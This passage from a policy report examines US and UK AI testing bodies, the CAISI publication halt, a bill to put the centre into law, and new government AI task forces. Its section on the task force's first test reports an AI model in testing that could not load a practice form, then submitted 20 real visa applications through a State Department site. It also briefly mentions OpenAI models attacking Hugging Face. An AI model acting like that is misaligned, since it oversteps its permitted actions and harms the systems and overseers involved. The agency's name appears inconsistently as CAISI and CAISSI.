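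His exit may have been less of a crisis than it sounds. An unnamed department official said that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. But if the department knew in April that it needed a permanent director, it had plenty of time to find one. Raman had reportedly been considering candidates for weeks when Fall left, and on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant.

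The halt to publication came between the two departures. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in the story that Hindustan Times carried, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the 2 June order into effect. The same people said White House officials had given a similar reason for removing the May announcement about Microsoft, Google and xAI.

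Some officials thought another motive was that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. These officials were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, answered on the record but did not address the halt. She praised Cairncross and said the entire administration was working closely together.

The halt itself is fairly well established, but the reasons given for it come from anonymous sources. One public document fits their account. The White House published a national security memo in the same week as the order, and the memo's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

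Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network might help somebody repeat the attack. But a centre can publish a score without describing the attack, and UK AISI has kept reporting its cyber results. Security concerns would justify withholding certain findings, or delaying them until the developer has fixed the fault. It is much harder to see how they would justify silence from June to November, including on models that anyone could already use.

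Not all the companies welcomed the change. OpenAI had published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and had talked to officials about preserving the centre's powers. OpenAI may believe in good testing, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian centre it knows. AI analysts told the Journal that national security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release.

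In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press mentions no answer.

In October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials, whom it did not name, would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, a White House official, blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House's role in managing the centre began in about April, the month Burns left. According to a summary of the report carried by CNA, neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could be reached immediately.

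In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same arrangement, but the AP's does not confirm that the three officials had moved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. No one has produced an example of the altered findings that critics fear, but outsiders would have little chance of spotting one because nothing has been published.

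The White House has also resisted releasing documents. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the administration's voluntary testing framework, in which CAISSI has a role. The two sides reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office then declined in a letter to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is documented in writing, unlike most of the year's events at the centre.

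### How the British institute developed

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, and in September the group changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned the temporary group into a standing technical centre, the AI Safety Institute.

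Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. Both governments wanted to avoid a word that had come to suggest policing what chatbots say. The British institute went on testing and publishing much as before.

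The institute has been close to the head of government for some time. Jade Leung, who helped set it up, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Critics in Washington treat such closeness as a threat to testers' independence, but in Britain it seems to have given the testers influence, probably because an insider took technical findings to the prime minister and nobody told the institute to stop publishing. A centre's ability to publish results that the head of government dislikes therefore matters more than its distance from that office.

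This arrangement depended heavily on one person. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser to the prime minister. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had been the institute's interim director since September 2025. Britain has also had leadership turnover, but it announced Leung's move openly and kept her in a senior role.

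### Money, staff and published work

Congress gave the US centre $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was the same as in each of the previous two years, although the models the centre tests had improved greatly. The Associated Press uses this figure when it puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts the US budget at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology, which the centre is spreading over two years. Both outlets' comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

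| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual budget** | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| **Staff** | Under a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
| **Pay** | Federal pay rules, well below what AI companies offer | Extra allowances for technical staff; advertised packages reached about £145,000 in 2025 |
| **Legal basis** | Executive decision; no statute of its own | Executive decision; no statute of its own |
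| **Published evaluations** | Several in 2024 and 2025; stopped in June 2026 | Continuing, including tests of cyber capabilities |

Neither centre can pay as much as the companies. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of government service. Short stays would bring in current knowledge from the companies, but the centre would lose people just as they became good at the job. Many would also go back to the companies whose models they had been testing.

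The table also suggests that legal status does not explain the difference between the two centres. British ministers could close or silence UK AISI about as easily as the White House silenced CAISI, but so far they have chosen to fund it and let it publish.

### The bill to write the centre into law

Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, has led the effort to give the US centre a basis in law. He argued in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and Kratsios agreed that Congress should act. An earlier bill, H.R. 8516, had a section on the centre, as did the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act'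 draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The version that advanced was much smaller. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would replace the bill's full text, would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. This would have been the centre's fourth name. Apparently by mistake, the amendment still uses "Standards and Innovation" in its entry for the law's table of contents.

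The centre would evaluate American and foreign AI systems and compare their capabilities. It would offer developers voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would help improve defences against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and model extraction, in which someone copies a model's abilities by querying it many times. It would also support voluntary standards and check whether companies adopt them. The bill gives the centre no regulatory or enforcement powers.

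The secretary would have three months to appoint a qualified director. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and to Kratsios's office.

**Money and staff.** The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about a quarter of the British budget. It lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, which is under $300,000. This would help it recruit, though the maximum salary is far below what the leading AI companies pay their best researchers.

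The secretary would send Congress an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on any new AI capabilities that matter for national security. The director would decide whether to publish an evaluation. The centre could not make public any information a company had supplied unless the company agreed, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity.

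The confidentiality rule is probably the hardest part of the bill to judge. Companies will share more if they know the information cannot be used against them, but a company could also veto the release of something the public ought to know. The text does not make clear whether the veto would cover the results of the centre's own tests on a model the company provides, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue that it does.

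The bill would make the centre more secure but not permanent, because the section would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

The committee agreed that $20 million was too little. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on expert hires. The chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding later. Transformer instead cites a procedural rule that stops bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million in this case.

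The argument for more money became stronger within a month. The July hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent CAISI's mission was, and repeated his estimate that the centre needed close to $100 million a year. Kratsios told him that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the larger sum.

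Despite this agreement, the bill still had not reached the House floor on 17 September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. He hoped to combine the bill with the rest of his package so that the House could vote on it all in December. The plan was risky because the package included a much more contentious proposal to override state laws on AI development for three years. It also left the Senate hardly any time, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses.

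### Which of the year's troubles the bill would have prevented

The bill's strongest protection is against abolition, which nobody attempted in 2026. A president could not close a centre that a statute requires, but the centre's work could still stop, as happened with the DHS committees while they continued to exist in law.

Burns could have lost his job in the same way under the bill, which sets no term for the director and does not restrict dismissal. Its three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment after the law takes effect, so it would not have required anyone to replace Fall by a particular date.

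The bill would have made the halt to publication somewhat harder to impose. It leaves the decision to publish with the director, so Cairncross would have had to persuade Fall, or get Lutnick to pressure him. An interim director whom the secretary can dismiss would probably not have resisted for long. A stronger bill would say that the director "shall" publish evaluations of models already on the market, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Officials who wanted to stop publication would then have had to break the law or get Congress to change it.

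Congress would have received some information from the annual report without having to ask, but not soon. The report is due within 90 days of the president's budget, usually around May. A May 2026 report would have come too early to mention the June halt, and the next one would have been a year away.

The bill would have done more about the centre's exclusion from decisions. It would have given the centre's director a legal right to take part in White House discussions between agencies. The director could then have objected to being left out of the early talks on Mythos, but only if those talks counted as a formal process. The bill would not have stopped the people who influenced the president on Mythos and Fable from phoning him.

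The bill also places the centre inside NIST, so moving the whole centre to the White House would have required another law. The bill would not have stopped three officials from working at the White House, or staff from answering informally to Cairncross and Kratsios. It even encourages some of the contact that critics worry about, by allowing the director to send assessments directly to Kratsios's office. This contact could be useful if the public could also see the assessments, but the bill does not guarantee public access.

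## Task forces run from the centre of government

The members of a task force are usually the officials who decide how the government responds to a dangerous model, but hardly any of them could test one. CAISSI could test such a model in 2026 but had little influence over the government's response.

The head of government sets a task force's question and picks its chair. The members are serving officials who keep the powers of their own offices, so once they agree on something, they can order their departments to do it. Much of the work is settling which department handles what and getting officials to share information. For technical findings, a task force depends on agencies with laboratories, advisory committees and what companies choose to disclose.

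### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the idea in September 2026, before it had a leader or its final name. "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did Space Force," he wrote, as ExecutiveGov reported. Unlike Space Force, a branch of the armed services that Congress created by law, the AI Force became a committee of officials assigned to write a report.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued for it on television the next day. Different agencies already oversee delivery drones, self-driving cars and medical diagnostics, and he wanted to keep AI regulation "use case and sector specific". He argued that as AI spreads into more industries, somebody at the White House has to connect those agencies. This is a sensible argument for a coordinator, since a fault in one widely used model could cause problems in several industries at once.

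The formal announcement came in a social media post on 4 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the task force to the executive order Trump signed on 29 September. But the order's purpose and implementation sections, which appear in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, deal only with terminology. The task force therefore seems to have little legal basis beyond the president's announcement and its own charter, and he could end it as easily as he created it.

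Its chair, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. He became director of national intelligence in August 2026 and coordinates 18 intelligence organisations. Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026) lists three vice-chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers;
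- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal hiring system.

Kupor is a less obvious choice than the others, but federal pay rules are one reason the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models. The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

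David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advise the task force from outside. FACA's rules on open meetings and balanced membership apply to groups with members from outside government. In a 2005 ruling on Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice only give advice, the task force can probably meet in private.

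In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, Trump wrote that the four leaders report to the chief of staff and to "the President of the United States (ME!)". He also told them to coordinate the government's contact with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not explain in the post how the task force should weigh these groups' views against one another.

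### What the charter asks

The public knows the charter mainly through the Wall Street Journal. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which summarises the Journal's account, the task force is to review AI-related risks and how the government now learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend how federal agencies could respond better "under existing authorities". That phrase suggests the task force is meant to seek better use of current law rather than new powers from Congress.

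The task force's report must also address what responsibility the federal government should have for AI. Clayton said in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* that the president wanted a group to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the task force is also meant to prevent "overregulation". The president has therefore partly answered the question he gave the task force, because a group meant to prevent overregulation is unlikely to conclude that the country has too little regulation.

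The report is due by 12 February 2027, which is 120 days after the task force adopted its charter.

### The first test

The task force issued its strongest instruction before it had a charter. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

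The White House responded by telling all AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) describe this as a shift to a more active stance. The task force warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted by Stan). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, Hoefer notes, NIST and two security agencies issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents during model training.

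Governments rarely move faster than this, although the three agencies must have started writing their guidance well before the task force met. The demand for immediate reporting is weaker than it sounds, because the task force cannot fine a company that keeps quiet. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but it is a law. Anthropic had volunteered the information, so the episode does not show whether a less willing company would comply.

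### From AI czar to task force

In American politics a "czar" is an official who coordinates policy on a subject across departments for the president. The title carries no legal powers. Sacks was the first AI czar of Trump's second term, and Clayton is his successor.

Sacks had influence with Trump but did not run a department. He covered cryptocurrency as well as AI and worked part-time as a special government employee. If an agency disagreed with him, his main remedy was to get Trump to intervene. Clayton can also go to Trump, but as director of national intelligence he has a staff and a budget, and his vice-chairs run their own agencies.

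Clayton's responsibilities have grown since October. On 19 November the White House announced that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had reportedly helped to stop CAISI's publications, was leaving. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was to replace him, but she could not hold the post even temporarily until the Senate confirmed her. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton took over in the meantime. He therefore leads the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the office that advises the president on cybersecurity.

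Combining the jobs should at least reduce the quarrels, common earlier in the year, over who is in charge of dangerous models. But a great deal then depends on how much attention one man can give to AI. An intelligence chief is also used to working in secret, and most people who could check the task force's conclusions have no clearance to see classified evidence.

### The Justice Department's task force

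Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force by memorandum on 13 October. He or two of his senior officials lead it, and its members come from the FBI and divisions including antitrust, criminal and national security. It absorbed the staff and open cases of a January 2026 task force set up to challenge state laws on AI.

The new body coordinates the department's AI cases, recommends enforcement priorities and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Blanche said it would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's internal controls. That guidance could affect companies more than anything in Clayton's report, because a company facing charges has a strong reason to care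 what prosecutors think of its controls.

When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review warns that this tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers somewhere besides the local prosecutor's office to make their case. To address the first problem, the memo directs the task force to avoid delays and lets prosecutors skip the notice in emergencies. The second is harder to fix, because a company that cannot persuade a prosecutor in California may do better with officials in Washington who are in regular contact with the White House.

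### The British AI Taskforce

Two months earlier, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, launched an AI Taskforce at the centre of government on 24 July 2026. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Taskforce answers to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham.

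The Taskforce's job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, especially in public services and economic growth. The announcement set no end date, so despite its name the Taskforce may become permanent. In the same announcement, the government said responsibility for UK AISI would move to the prime minister's expanded office, where the Taskforce sits.

Jade Leung connects the two bodies. After September she became vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, so she can bring the institute's findings to the people deciding where the government will use AI. Her earlier job as the prime minister's adviser covered economic growth as well as national security, according to the Cabinet Office, and Narayan credited her with helping to establish AI Growth Zones. She therefore knows both sides of the argument, but the connection would be more reliable if it did not depend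 on one person who has just given up full-time work in government.

| | Super Intelligence Force | British AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 4 October 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| **Chair** | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Lord Vallance, former chief scientific adviser |
| **Reports to** | President and his chief of staff | AI minister and head of the civil service; the chair reports to the prime minister |
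| **Main purpose** | Report on risks and the federal role; coordinate agencies | Growth, public services and the government's AI strategy |
| **Where it can get test results** | CAISSI and other agencies | UK AISI, in the same office |
| **Deadline** | 12 February 2027 for its report | None announced |

### What closeness to the leader buys

British ministers cite the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as proof that a small unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can get exceptional results. Their announcement credits Vallance with leading it, but he mainly helped set it up, and its chair for most of that year was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist. The taskforce did work well, but its goal of securing effective vaccines was unusually clear and its success was easy to judge, whereas "transform public services" is a much vaguer assignment.

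The easiest benefit to demonstrate is that these task forces bring attention to AI. Narayan said that AI was "now at the UK Cabinet's table", and within two months of its creation the American task force had met the six companies that signed the White House Accord and agreed dates with them for carrying it out. A commentator in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* called Clayton's remit "a fine starting place" for a government that had paid too little attention to the AI industry. This attention also brings power over departments. Clayton has worked with the Treasury, the National Security Council and the Pentagon's research officials, who all have more reason to respond to him than to an acting director at NIST.

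Money is a weaker argument for running a task force from the centre of government, at least in the United States. Congress funds CAISSI, so a president who wanted more testing could move some staff and funds around but could not by himself give CAISSI the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament has more control over spending, but the July announcement gave no funding figure for the Taskforce or for UK AISI.

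### What it costs

A body that answers to one leader's office is exposed to changes there. When Trump announced the American task force, its leaders were to report to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. By late November Stephen Miller had replaced her. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person who said that replacing Cairncross was one of Miller's first tasks and that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. That may be a good reason to replace him, but two of the people who mattered most to the task force's work left before it was halfway to its deadline.

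UK AISI has done better so far. It has continued under three prime ministers from two parties, but it belonged to a department for nearly all of that time. Its new place at the centre of government depends more on who is prime minister. Burnham's successor might want a different structure there and would then have to decide where to put the institute.

The more serious drawback is that political staff can influence findings before anyone else sees them. Critics of CAISSI's ties to the White House fear this. Congressional Democrats already accuse the administration of being too deferential to technology companies and slow to explain a series of outages that hit banks, airlines and federal agencies after they installed fixes for flaws that AI had found.

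In Britain, the prime minister's office now has conflicting interests, because the Taskforce exists to spread AI through the public sector while UK AISI looks for reasons to be careful with it. Everyone the July announcement quotes in favour of the arrangement is part of it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it will work. In the arrangement's favour, the institute was still publishing alarming results in December, when it reported that OpenAI's models had solved its hardest cyberattack test. But those results concerned an American company's models and did not embarrass any British minister.

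Trump's renaming of AI is one kind of political editing that is already public. It applies to agencies' reports, policy documents and websites, and Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve the public's view of a technology that many Americans distrust. The new name does not change any test results, but it shows that the White House cares how official documents on AI sound and is prepared to dictate some of the words.

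### How anyone could tell

American political staff have altered scientific findings in at least one well-documented case. In 2002 and 2003 Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil industry lobbyist, edited drafts of government climate reports to make the science look less certain. The public found out in 2005, after Rick Piltz resigned from the office that coordinated the research and passed on drafts with handwritten changes that the final reports alone would not have revealed.

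The same is true of Clayton's report. If it recommends little new regulation, the reason could be heavy editing or that officials sincerely share the president's opinion. Bessent had called some AI leaders' warnings alarmist before the task force first met, so nobody would need to rewrite his contribution to match the president's opinion.

A statement from the 3 December meeting with the Accord's signatories shows how hard it is for outsiders to interpret official assessments. CNA reported that officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the codes that protect data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be right, but the wording would also fit a serious threat that is a year away, or an immediate one to a few systems. A reader would need the technical assessment behind the statement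 to know whether specialists chose "immediate and widespread" or somebody added it later.

The best evidence would be a dated draft by the technical staff to compare with the published version. Getting one from the White House will be difficult because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers, and their records usually stay closed until at least five years after the president leaves office. Drafts kept by CAISSI or another agency are easier to request, although officials can still withhold classified material and internal deliberations. PCAST's risk study may be easier to use. If PCAST publishes it separately, readers can check whether the task force's report omits or weakens any of its warnings. This would reveal only changes made after PCAST finished, and Sacks has a part in both the study and the report.

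Tests by a second laboratory can sometimes expose a misleading official assessment, as a leaked draft would. If the White House described a model as safe and UK AISI then broke through its safeguards in an afternoon, the White House would face questions about the discrepancy. There might be an innocent explanation, since the two could have tested different versions or asked different questions. A centre can reduce this ambiguity by publishing its methods, and what it would count as a dangerous result, before it starts testing.

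Congress will have more reason to investigate once Democrats take control in January 2027, a few weeks before the report is due. Their committees will be able to subpoena drafts and question officials under oath. The White House could claim executive privilege over some of the papers, and a court fight might last until the report is no longer useful. The staff who wrote the first drafts could probably tell a committee more quickly what had changed.

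The British arrangement would face its hardest test so far if the Taskforce wanted to use a model in public services and UK AISI found that model unsafe. It would pass if the institute published the finding and Burnham's office delayed the purchase.

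## The case for and against permanent public expertise

UK AISI could publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister's office only if it employed people who could test the model and expected to keep their jobs afterwards. The general claim is that some of the people with technical knowledge of AI safety should be salaried public staff who stay when the government changes. These staff would not need power over companies, and ministers could still take most of their advice from outsiders and political appointees. Engineers at a testing centre could leave after five years on average, as long as enough of them stayed through each election to teach the newcomers.

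The first AI testing centres opened only in 2023, so most of the evidence on whether permanent public expertise is worth paying for comes from older bodies and from theory.

### Arguments for permanent staff

A company that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to describe it as safe. Officials who cannot test the model, or at least read the company's results critically, have to trust that claim. So a government that intends to act on such claims needs its own experts. In Congress, the gap in expertise is often more basic. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staff come to him with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI." Companies are ready to advise them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. In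 a letter published by the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2023), lawmakers warned that such gaps give companies an easy way to become Congress's technical advisers.

Instead of employing permanent experts, a government could hire a private evaluator or a university laboratory when it needs one. That would work for many tests, but somebody in government would still have to choose the evaluator, decide what it should look for and notice if its report is poor. The option of hiring outside experts is a good reason to keep the permanent staff small, but not to eliminate it.

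Permanent staff also retain knowledge that officials need to interpret a new test result, such as how earlier models did, which tests turned out to be misleading and what the company promised after its last incident. Staff write down only some of this, so a government that dissolves a testing body loses knowledge that the next one will have to rebuild.

Documents can outlast the people who wrote them, though. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, left more than 100,000 pages of reports and papers, according to its *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* recounts that in November 2001, after someone had killed five people by mailing anthrax spores, lawmakers at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction. This example only partly supports the objection,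 because the facts about anthrax had hardly changed in eight years, whereas a report on the AI models of 2018 would have been nearly useless in 2026.

Another argument for permanence is that it encourages people to become experts. Some of what a public tester needs to know is useful only in government, such as how to get a finding to a minister in time. People will spend years learning such things only if they expect to stay and to be listened to, so a government that wants this kind of expertise has to offer both. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this bargain mathematically.

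In the model, a legislature employs an official for up to two periods and decides how much freedom to give him over policy. The right policy depends on circumstances that he can understand only if he first pays for expertise, in time and effort. "Zealots" are officials who care about the policy itself. "Slackers" care only about pay, and the private sector pays better. In simplified notation, a zealot will become an expert if

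*G₁ + p × (G₂ − L) > C*

Here G₁ is what he gains from making better-informed decisions in the first period, and p is the chance that he can stay for the second if he wants to. G₂ is what he gains by staying as an expert with more freedom, rather than leaving the decisions to a newcomer. L is the pay he gives up by staying, and C is the cost of becoming an expert.

Suppose G₁ is 4, G₂ is 15, L is 5 and C is 10. An official who is sure he can stay gains 14, which is more than C, so the effort is worth it. If he has only an even chance of staying, the gain falls to 9, which is less than C, and he does not make the effort.

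Job security alone is not enough, because an expert with no freedom over policy gains little by staying. Slackers never become experts, since they don't value that freedom. The legislature can therefore have experts with strong opinions or no experts. In this model, it cannot have "neutral competence", the old ideal of skilled civil servants who serve any policy equally well. It may reasonably prefer no experts if the subject is simple or if the officials' opinions are very far from its own.

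The argument is weaker for skills that employers outside government also want. People learn to test AI models without any promise from a government, because companies will pay them to do it. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge this, but their result holds as long as part of the expertise loses its value outside government. For an AI tester, that part would include knowledge of past classified tests and of how agencies make decisions.

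The model also has to be adapted slightly to cover testing centres, whose staff do not set policy. The nearest equivalent to setting policy is probably the freedom to choose tests, publish the results and have officials take notice. If this freedom has the same effect, stopping CAISI's publications in June 2026 gave its staff a reason to leave, as well as withholding its findings from the public.

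Staff with secure posts should also report unwelcome findings more often. An official who finds a fault in a model that his superiors like takes a risk by saying so, and the risk is smaller if they cannot easily dismiss him. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members*, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security predicted that the dismissals of January 2025 would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to hear.

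The same man's experience supports a good objection, which is that advisers don't need a secure government post to speak up. At one meeting he asked whether a popular proposal was unconstitutional. A colleague with a law degree confirmed that it was, and the committee dropped it. A part-time adviser with a career elsewhere may well be more candid than an official who cannot lose his job but wants a promotion. Job security makes honest reporting safer, but it does not stop superiors from editing or withholding a report. And if Gailmard and Patty are right that the experts who stay are the ones with strong opinions, some of them may still slant their findings.

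### Arguments against

Voters choose a president partly for his policies, and he needs advice from people who want those policies to succeed, which career staff may not. Gailmard and Patty cite research which found that senior career officials were fairly liberal even late in Ronald Reagan's presidency. So a president should be free to choose his own experts. Gary Peters of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee conceded this right even while protesting against the 2025 dismissals. Political appointees can also be experts. Lindsey Gailmard's thesis (2023) argues that presidents pick some of their more junior appointees for their policy knowledge, and that they may substitute for career staff.

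A president can choose who interprets a test without choosing who runs it. A president who distrusts the testers can ignore their results, which Congress or the next president may still want. Replacing the testers every four years would also make it harder to compare results across administrations.

AI skills go out of date quickly. Staff with secure jobs have less reason to keep up, and a government cannot easily replace them when they fall behind, so it could end up with permanent experts on old models. Falling behind is a real danger for individual experts, but a permanent centre can keep hiring new ones. Its staff also get regular access to unreleased models, which helps them stay up to date, while a temporary body would have to negotiate that access from scratch. Some parts of the job, such as designing a fair test or protecting a company's secrets, change slowly.

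The argument about pay is harder to answer. Neither CAISSI nor UK AISI can match what AI companies pay, so a public centre will tend to lose its best people.

*Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) compares two parts of the US Treasury. One ran the government's bond auctions, a skill few private employers need. The other employs bank examiners, who learn to judge a bank's risks and take a demanding three-part exam within their first few years. In 2011, 4.6% of the bond office's employees left government service, compared with 8.7% at the bank regulator. Many of the examiners who left did so in their first ten years, around the time they could show private employers what they had learned.

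The regulator still kept more than 90% of its employees that year. Among staff with 20 to 25 years of service, 38% earned over $150,000, compared with 8% at the bond office. Cameron and colleagues argue that an agency whose staff have marketable skills can keep its motivated employees if pay rises steeply on promotion, while those who mainly want money leave. This is encouraging, but the figures cover two offices in one year, and the gap between public and private pay is presumably much larger in AI than in bank supervision. In their model, the more closely a president's political appointee controls an agency's work, the less its staff invest in expertise, and good pay policy cannot fully remove this trade-off.

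A standing body may also defend its own mission. People who join a safety centre usually worry about safety already, and its budget depends on others worrying too, so they have two reasons to find danger. Most politicians cannot check their work. OTA had some trouble of this kind. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to lead federal technology policy instead of just serving committees, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. He drew up the office's own list of priorities, which ranged from space technology to inflation.

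The usual answer is outside scrutiny. Sean Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* uses a model to show that a legislature can reduce an agency's knowledge advantage by investigating the subject itself before delegating authority. That investigation costs money, and for AI it would require a second group of experts. Closing the body after a year or two is cheaper but does not always end its mission. When the National Security Commission on AI closed, for example, its chairman paid for a successor.

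The last argument, which that commission also illustrates, is that temporary bodies can recruit better people. A former head of Google might serve for two years but would be unlikely to take a permanent civil service job, so a government that wants the best advice should seek it through short appointments. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who favours more experts in Congress, partly agrees. He told Transformer that permanent offices would attract people who knew far more about AI than the average legislator, but not people at the cutting edge of the field.

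Even eminent experts may have to wait for security clearance before they can start work. The former Homeland Security adviser recalls that early in Barack Obama's presidency, the White House wanted quick advice on cybersecurity and asked for temporary clearances for outside experts. The department replied that its rules did not allow them for the most sensitive intelligence. One very well-known expert missed meetings because his clearance had lapsed. A commission appointed for a year could lose much of that time to such delays, and would still need somebody else to supply test results. The best people for a commission are mostly not the people who keep a testing programme going, so the argument supports having both.

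### The Office of Technology Assessment
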